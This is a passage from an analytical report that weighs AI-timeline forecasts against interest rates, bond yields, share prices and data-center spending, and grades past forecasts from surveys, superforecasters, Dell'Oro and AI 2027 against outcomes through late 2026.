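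The people with the best evidence usually cannot publish it, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has since offered six METR employees access to its offices and researchers similar to what its own staff have. This should make their judgments better informed, but it gives outsiders no additional data.

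Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. He also observes the company's own board without a vote. He gave his estimate as a private citizen, and readers can't tell how much of it rests on what he has seen inside OpenAI. However, he wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they have improved their security, which would cost OpenAI money. This view gives him little financial reason to exaggerate, though people who campaign for a pause have their own reason to emphasize early dates.

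Few of the researchers in AI Impacts' sample are selling a product or running a campaign, but most have seen only publicly released models.

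## What market prices and the spending itself imply

Unlike survey respondents, investors can lose a lot of money if they are wrong, so some economists look for forecasts of AI in market prices. Interest rates are a good place to start because a transformed economy would affect everyone who saves or borrows, including people who own no technology shares.

### The interest-rate test

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and would rather borrow against their future income. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. If enough people expected either outcome from AI, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would rise. A standard formula gives the size of the rise:

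real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Impatience is how much more people value spending now than later, partly because they might die first. Aversion is how much they dislike being poorer at one time than at another. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and aversion at 1, so growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Estimates of aversion range from 0.5 to 5 in the studies used in their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

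| Expected growth per year | Real rate, aversion 0.5 | Real rate, aversion 1 | Real rate, aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with prices, measure the real interest rate directly. On November 23, 2026, TIPS yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over 30, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). These yields are consistent with ordinary economic growth, as are the yields they imply for 2036 to 2056, which average about 3.4%.

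Nobody is certain of 10% growth, however, and uncertainty weakens the effect. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that growth will stay at 2% for 30 years and a 50% chance that it will jump to 10% after the first ten years. With aversion at 1, the 30-year real yield would be 3% if they were sure of the slow path and 8.3% if they were sure of the fast one. With even odds it would be 4.7%, well below the midpoint, because people value savings more in the future where they are poorer.

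The 30-year yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and it has since risen by almost as much as the 1.7 points in this example. If AI had caused the whole rise, investors would now think rapid growth from the mid-2030s about as likely as not. They clearly don't expect anything as dramatic as the forecasts with the soonest dates. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, followed by 30% growth or human extinction, would raise 30-year yields by 13 points. A 50% chance within ten years would raise them by 6.5 points.

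The link between real rates and growth has some historical support. In American, British, Australian and Canadian data, Chow and colleagues found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten to 20 years. But those economies never grew at anything like 10% a year, and the 20-year periods overlap heavily. The ten-year TIPS yield reached its record, 4.41%, in January 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, but the American economy grew by less than 2% a year over the next decade.

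### Bond yields around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at days when investors learned something new about AI, to separate its effect on yields from other influences. The latest version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields moved over the weeks before and after each date, then did the same for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years.

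Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce movements this extreme about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases near which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. It persisted when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one release, but became statistically insignificant when they left out certain pairs or trios.

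The formula predicts the opposite. Taken literally, it implies that the average release lowered the annual growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points, or made them less worried about a catastrophe. Over 30 releases, the expected slowdown would total about 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

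AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the wages of people who hold safe bonds. The bondholders would then save more, and yields would fall even if the whole economy grew faster. In a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues' formula gives a rate of 12% for the same growth.

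Chow and colleagues anticipated the point about inequality. They argued that wealthy investors have the most influence on interest rates, so if a few people became very rich, their wish to spend early would still push rates up. But wealthy households save a larger share of their income, and their additional savings could push rates down instead. Until this dispute is settled, low yields are weak evidence against early transformation.

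In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer another explanation for the same falls in yields. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If that explained the falls, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern.

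Yields may also depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developer can run, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. That would fit Maresca's explanation, since open models probably spread the gains more widely.

### What else moves interest rates

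In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI explains the rise of about one percentage point in the long-run real interest rate since 2020. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around 26 AI releases. News about government budgets explained about 20% of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve explained none. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their data end in September 2025, before the ten-year real yield rose by about another point.

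That later rise has several possible causes unrelated to AI. On November 19, 2026, the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) links high real yields to inflation of 3.8% and an expected increase in the Federal Reserve's rate. In Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?*, the economist Menzie Chinn blames government borrowing, slowing growth and a loss of confidence in American policy.

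AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting it to transform the economy, so a rise in yields is not necessarily a forecast of growth. Data center owners want to borrow for decades at fixed rates, and they compete with the government for the same lenders. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) describe this effect in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*. Their article for the Dallas Fed (2026) cites Wall Street estimates that companies with good credit ratings will issue about $300 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Those bonds could add as much as an eighth of the long-term interest-rate risk that the government's own borrowing adds to the market.

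Investors may also struggle to bet on events decades away. Chow and colleagues suggested betting against long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when yields rise. If a bond fund's price drops by about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise, a three-point rise would cut it by 60%, and they thought professional investors unlikely to ignore such a large profit. But an investor whose prediction comes true in 2036 has to cover the cost of the bet for ten years first, and no one could collect on a bet on human extinction. At the same rate, the rise in 30-year yields since 2022 would have cut the fund's price by about 30%, so anyone who placed the bet then and held on has probably made money, whatever caused the rise.

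### Share prices

Share prices are harder to interpret than yields. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. In a simple model where dividends grow as fast as the economy, the value of a share is

this year's dividend / (real interest rate − growth)

If impatience is 1% and aversion is 2, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5% and a share price of 33 times the dividend. Growth of 10% gives an interest rate of 21% and a share price of nine times the dividend. If aversion is 1, faster growth doesn't change the ratio of price to dividend. So the stock market could rise while investors expect no transformation, or fall while they expect a big one. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around AI releases.

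Individual companies can still become more valuable by taking a larger share of the economy's profits. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. If a buyer at the closing price wants a return of 10% a year for ten years, and Anthropic is by then worth 20 times its annual profit, the company would have to be worth about $4.5 trillion in 2036 and earn about $230 billion a year. That profit is more than three times its current annualized revenue, but only about half a percent of American GDP if the economy grows at its usual pace. Buyers can therefore expect Anthropic to become one of the most profitable companies in the world without expecting AI to transform hospitals or building sites.

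The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., while Lifland's group and others were moving their dates for powerful AI earlier. Higher interest rates explain only a small part of the fall. Ten-year real yields rose by 0.25 percentage points between the September and November auctions, which would reduce the value of a share worth 30 times its dividend by about 7%. Most of the rest probably reflects doubts about financing and profits. Investors can believe that AI will improve quickly and still conclude that they paid too much for chip companies.

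### Does the spending reveal a forecast?

Technology companies are risking far more on AI than most investors are. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that the five hyperscalers risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending, so the spending reflects what they expect. In their model, the AI sector occasionally has a productivity boom, and companies invest in anticipation. For the model to match the spending projected through 2027, a boom must multiply the sector's productivity by about 2.7. They assume an independent 50% chance of such a boom in each of two years. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, average economic growth in the model rises from 2% to 7%.

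In Chow and colleagues' formula, 7% growth would imply real rates of about 8%, so the hyperscalers appear far more optimistic than bond investors. In the Macro Musings episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Maresca's model is one way to reconcile the spending with interest rates. A simpler possibility is that the companies expect less growth than their spending implies.

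Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% figure, and the spending data can't confirm it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are also unlikely to go bankrupt, because they have large profits from other businesses. They could survive a failed investment in AI, so they can invest without being sure it will succeed.

The companies also have reasons to build that don't depend on their forecasts for the 2030s. Customers already want more computing than the companies can supply. A cloud company in that position would build even if it expected AI to stop improving, as long as demand lasted long enough for it to recover the cost of the servers.

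Fear of falling behind can justify building even when a boom is unlikely. Suppose that overbuilding would cost a company $200 billion, while having too little capacity in a boom would cost it $1.8 trillion of future business. Building makes sense if the chance of a boom is above

200 / (200 + 1,800) = 10%

If the company could recover half of the $200 billion by renting out the unused machines, the threshold would fall to about 5%. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, described this kind of imbalance in July 2024, when he told investors that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. Heavy spending by such a company shows that it takes the possibility of a boom seriously, but not that it thinks one is likely, let alone soon. Each company's construction also makes its competitors more afraid of having too little computing capacity.

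### Contracts that would separate the motives

The terms on which companies build and borrow are better evidence of their beliefs than how much they build and borrow. A company convinced that AI will transform the economy by 2030 should want to secure computing for the years afterward and keep as much of the profit as possible, while a company that is unsure should pay for the option to get out of its commitments.

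| Choice | Confident of early transformation | Unsure, or serving current demand | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing contracts | Large, binding, and growing after 2030 | Short or easy to cancel | Anthropic's obligations average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, then $30 billion |
| Ownership of data centers | Keep most of it | Leave it to outside investors | Meta owns a fifth of its Louisiana and Texas projects |
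| Raising money | Long-term debt at fixed rates | Shares, which spread the losses | Both, on a large scale |

Anthropic's contracts show strong confidence about this decade. If the company still plans as cautiously as Dario Amodei described in 2025, it sees about a 90% chance of being able to pay for them. That is a bold forecast of its own sales, but $117 billion a year is less than half a percent of American GDP. The drop in contracted spending after 2030 is weak evidence of doubt, since Anthropic can still add contracts.

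When Meta announced the financing of its Louisiana data center in October 2025, it said the leases would run for four years at first, with options to extend. If Meta leaves early, it may have to compensate the owners, up to a limit. Meta would have little use for this flexibility if it were certain that it would need the building for decades.

Borrowing at long fixed rates is weak evidence of confidence, because property companies and utilities do the same for buildings that last as long. Selling shares is stronger evidence of what a company expects. A company that expected growth of 10% should prefer to borrow at today's real rates, before they rise, and keep the gains for its existing owners. Alphabet chose to sell shares in June 2026, although it could also borrow cheaply. It may have wanted to protect its credit rating, but the sale also means that new shareholders will bear part of the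 loss if the data centers don't pay off.

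## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Many short-term forecasts about AI have reached their target dates since 2024, though forecasts for 2040 can't be checked yet. AI models' test scores, AI companies' revenue and data center spending mostly grew faster than forecasters expected. GDP and employment changed about as little as most of them expected.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI, asked its X followers and newsletter readers to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI later compared 421 people's answers with what happened. About 73% of these respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years of it or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as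 bad as human extinction.

The forecasters could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Between 111 and 149 people did so for each question, and the last column shows how many of their ranges contained the result.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
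| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

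On average, 77% of the ranges contained the result, so the group judged its own uncertainty fairly well. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. In December 2024, while people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median answer was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterward.

Many forecasters wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They made a similar mistake about OpenAI, which raised its own risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high after they had given this only a 30% chance.

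Forecasts were furthest off on revenue, but only about half of that error came from underestimating growth. The rest came from a starting figure that was too low. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion, or 1.4 times as much. Forecasters then expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, when it grew almost 4.8-fold.

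### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did so somewhat less. Company leaders were too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. Todd also scored his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

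| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
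| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (annualized) | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters, including Todd | Not large | Not large |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both test scores, so the typical panelist's forecasts were further off. He expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came within three percentage points of that more than three years early.

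Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed test scores rise by a steady number of points, but they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) grow by a constant factor. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 knew only that the best FrontierMath score had risen from 2% to 40% in a year. Adding points at the same rate would give 69% by September 2026, while multiplying the odds at the same rate would give 90%, close to the actual 94%. However, the odds calculation depends heavily on the starting score, and using o3's 24% instead of 2% gives only 54%.

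Outdated starting figures also caused some of the errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel started from an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours in spring 2026 and expected 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year, but according to Todd, a model had reached three hours in April. If a quantity doubles every four months, a forecaster who gets the growth rate right but starts from a figure four months old will predict half the correct value.

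### Mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

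Later forecasts were better, though still too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its panel, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

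The survey's date for proving theorems was inconsistent with its other answers even when it came out. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2042, which was 12 years before their date for proving theorems, one of those tasks. This suggests that many respondents answered each question separately. The mistake is a good reason to distrust the survey's other dates, but a weaker reason to move them all decades earlier, because a computer can check a proof and give an AI system immediate feedback, which few occupations allow.

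### Data center spending

Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, has published forecasts of worldwide data center spending every few months, so its revisions are easy to follow. *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025) came out in February, and *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025) raised the forecast that August.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | More than $1 trillion a year by 2029 |
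| August 2025 | $1.2 trillion in 2029 |
| September 2025 | Growth of more than 30% in 2025, then slower growth in 2026 |
| Early 2026 | $1.7 trillion in 2030 |
| March 2026 | More than $1 trillion in 2026 |

The year in which spending was forecast to reach $1 trillion moved from 2029 to 2026 in 13 months. Even a forecast for 2025 made in September of that year was too low. Dell'Oro Group (2025) expected growth of more than 30%. Growth of 30% would have meant about $600 billion, but spending grew by 57%, to $726 billion, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). Dell'Oro also expected growth to slow in 2026, but Dell'Oro Group (2026) later forecast a total above $1 trillion for that year.

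The 2025 forecasts by Bank of America and TrendForce were also far below what the companies now plan to spend. Higher prices explain part of the gap. Dell'Oro analyst Baron Fung said memory costs had risen by double digits, and Dell'Oro Group (2026) suspected that some customers had bought early to avoid further increases. So the number of machines has probably exceeded expectations by less than spending has.

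Dell'Oro still expects growth to slow sharply. Business Journal Daily's *AI Boom Will Drive Data Center Capital Expenditures to $1.7T by 2030* gives its longer forecast, which implies growth of only about 14% a year if spending is just over $1 trillion in 2026 and reaches $1.7 trillion in 2030. Dell'Oro's February 2025 forecast assumed a similar slowdown, which did not come. Growth will have to slow eventually because spending can't outgrow the economy forever, but Dell'Oro's record gives little reason to trust its timing.

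### The record of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project included many dated predictions in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, so that it could grade them later. It measures the pace of events against the scenario. If the scenario has a model reaching a certain test score after 12 months and a real model reaches it after 16, the pace is 75%.

The group's February 2026 review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure is an average by category, which the group preferred because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%, but part of the increase may come from grading different questions, since that review dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute.

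The scenario predicted the general course of events well. It described coding agents that companies find useful but still can't fully trust, and it called its early 2026 chapter "Coding Automation". It was less accurate about politics and competition. It had the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the group put the lead at no more than two months. The predicted merger of China's AI projects has not happened, as far as the group knows, and public concern about AI grew much less than predicted. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's estimate Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

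Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later after publishing AI 2027, and then earlier again. AI Futures Project listed their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it now defines as TED-AI, though some of the older dates rest on looser definitions. The last row comes from its April 2026 report that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
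|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The group's dates moved earlier again in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later. The calculation depends on one company and on METR's rough estimate of how much AI contributed.

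From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier and never moved later. A forecaster whose date keeps moving in one direction is probably reacting too slowly, because a forecast should already include any change they can see coming. In 2021 Lifland had deliberately leaned toward late dates because he thought people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. That was reasonable, but it made his forecasts of near-term progress less accurate for several years. Revisions since April 2025 have gone both ways, which is a better sign, but they have been large. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later in the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, and more than half of that change had reversed by April 2026.

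Mowshowitz worries that some people are now overreacting, but he also thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

### Does the pattern hold?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions, 38 of which have come due. The participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

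| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
| Four AI results, average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

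Some forecasts about AI were also too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast of 15 people was 65.7%, but the best model reached 40.7%. The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. People who followed AI closely and answered just after an impressive release could easily expect too much.

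The underestimates are also not all independent, and a dozen missed forecasts may come from two or three mistakes. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer security, so someone who failed to foresee them would have been wrong on all of these tests. Most of the unexpected revenue came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their demand for computing explains part of the unexpected spending.

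The accurate forecasts about GDP and employment deserve only modest credit. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, such as GDP. Many forecasters may also have correctly predicted small economic effects because they underestimated how capable AI would become. If AI can do much more than they expected and GDP has still hardly responded, then either new capabilities take longer to affect the economy than they assumed, or test scores are a weaker measure of useful work. In both cases, economic change would come later than they assumed after AI reaches a given capability.

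Revenue fits this account less well, because customers wouldn't pay $100 billion a year for AI that only did well on tests. Epoch AI takes the revenue result as a sign that AI is becoming useful faster than even optimistic forecasters thought. But $100 billion is about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of the customers are outside the United States, so revenue can far exceed expectations while national statistics barely change.

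### Which forecasts people score

Whether past forecasts seem to have overestimated or underestimated AI can depend on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of a mathematics gold medal came true. The other four gave dates that were too early, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This list suggests that people overestimate AI, the opposite of what Todd found.

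Both conclusions partly reflect which errors can be detected so far. Whatever the true pace, a bold forecast for 2025 that has been proved wrong by 2026 was too early, while a cautious forecast for around 2054 can have been proved wrong only if the event has already happened. Forecasts of a value on a fixed date, like those in the AI Digest survey, avoid this problem because they can turn out too high or too low.

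Another safeguard is to grade every prediction, so that bad ones can't be quietly forgotten. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but that took longer. Its predictions about companies' products and AI adoption did much better than those about investment and geopolitics. The report grades its own predictions, so its "partly right" grades deserve some suspicion.

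Scorecards of famous essays have a different problem, because many of the predictions can't be graded yet. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades the 2024 essay of that name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI by 2027. It found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. People remember the essay because Aschenbrenner expected so much progress. Nobody has compiled a similar scorecard for the forgotten essays of 2024, so this one can't show whether he had a good method or was one of many people guessing.

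### From next year to 2050

Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are weak evidence that a forecaster is right about dates decades away. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but a difference that size would often arise by chance. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-run risks to humanity.

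People who disagree about 2050 may still agree about next year. Ege Erdil and Lifland could both expect a benchmark to reach 80%, even though Erdil thinks the benchmark is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. Suppose a reader thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who expects AI to transform the economy early and one who expects it late. If the first gave a 50% chance to what happened and the second gave it 40%, the first one's chance of being right rises only from 50% to 56%. Ten such results would raise it to 90% if they were independent, but benchmark results are not.

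A single wrong number can also make a long-range forecast fail. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI was close on company spending and computing costs. But it assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, based mainly on data from an easy image-recognition task, and they improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, that is the difference between algorithms becoming 3.7 times as efficient and 243 times as efficient. Cotra had named this as the least certain part of the forecast. Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, which shows skill at forecasting the coming year but not which of today's long-range models contains a similar error.

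The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Several concern the economy, such as how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, and how much of American GDP comes from software and information services. Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. These results will be more informative about long-range forecasts than another year of test scores, but the hyperscalers will have to commit most of this decade's spending before the results are known.
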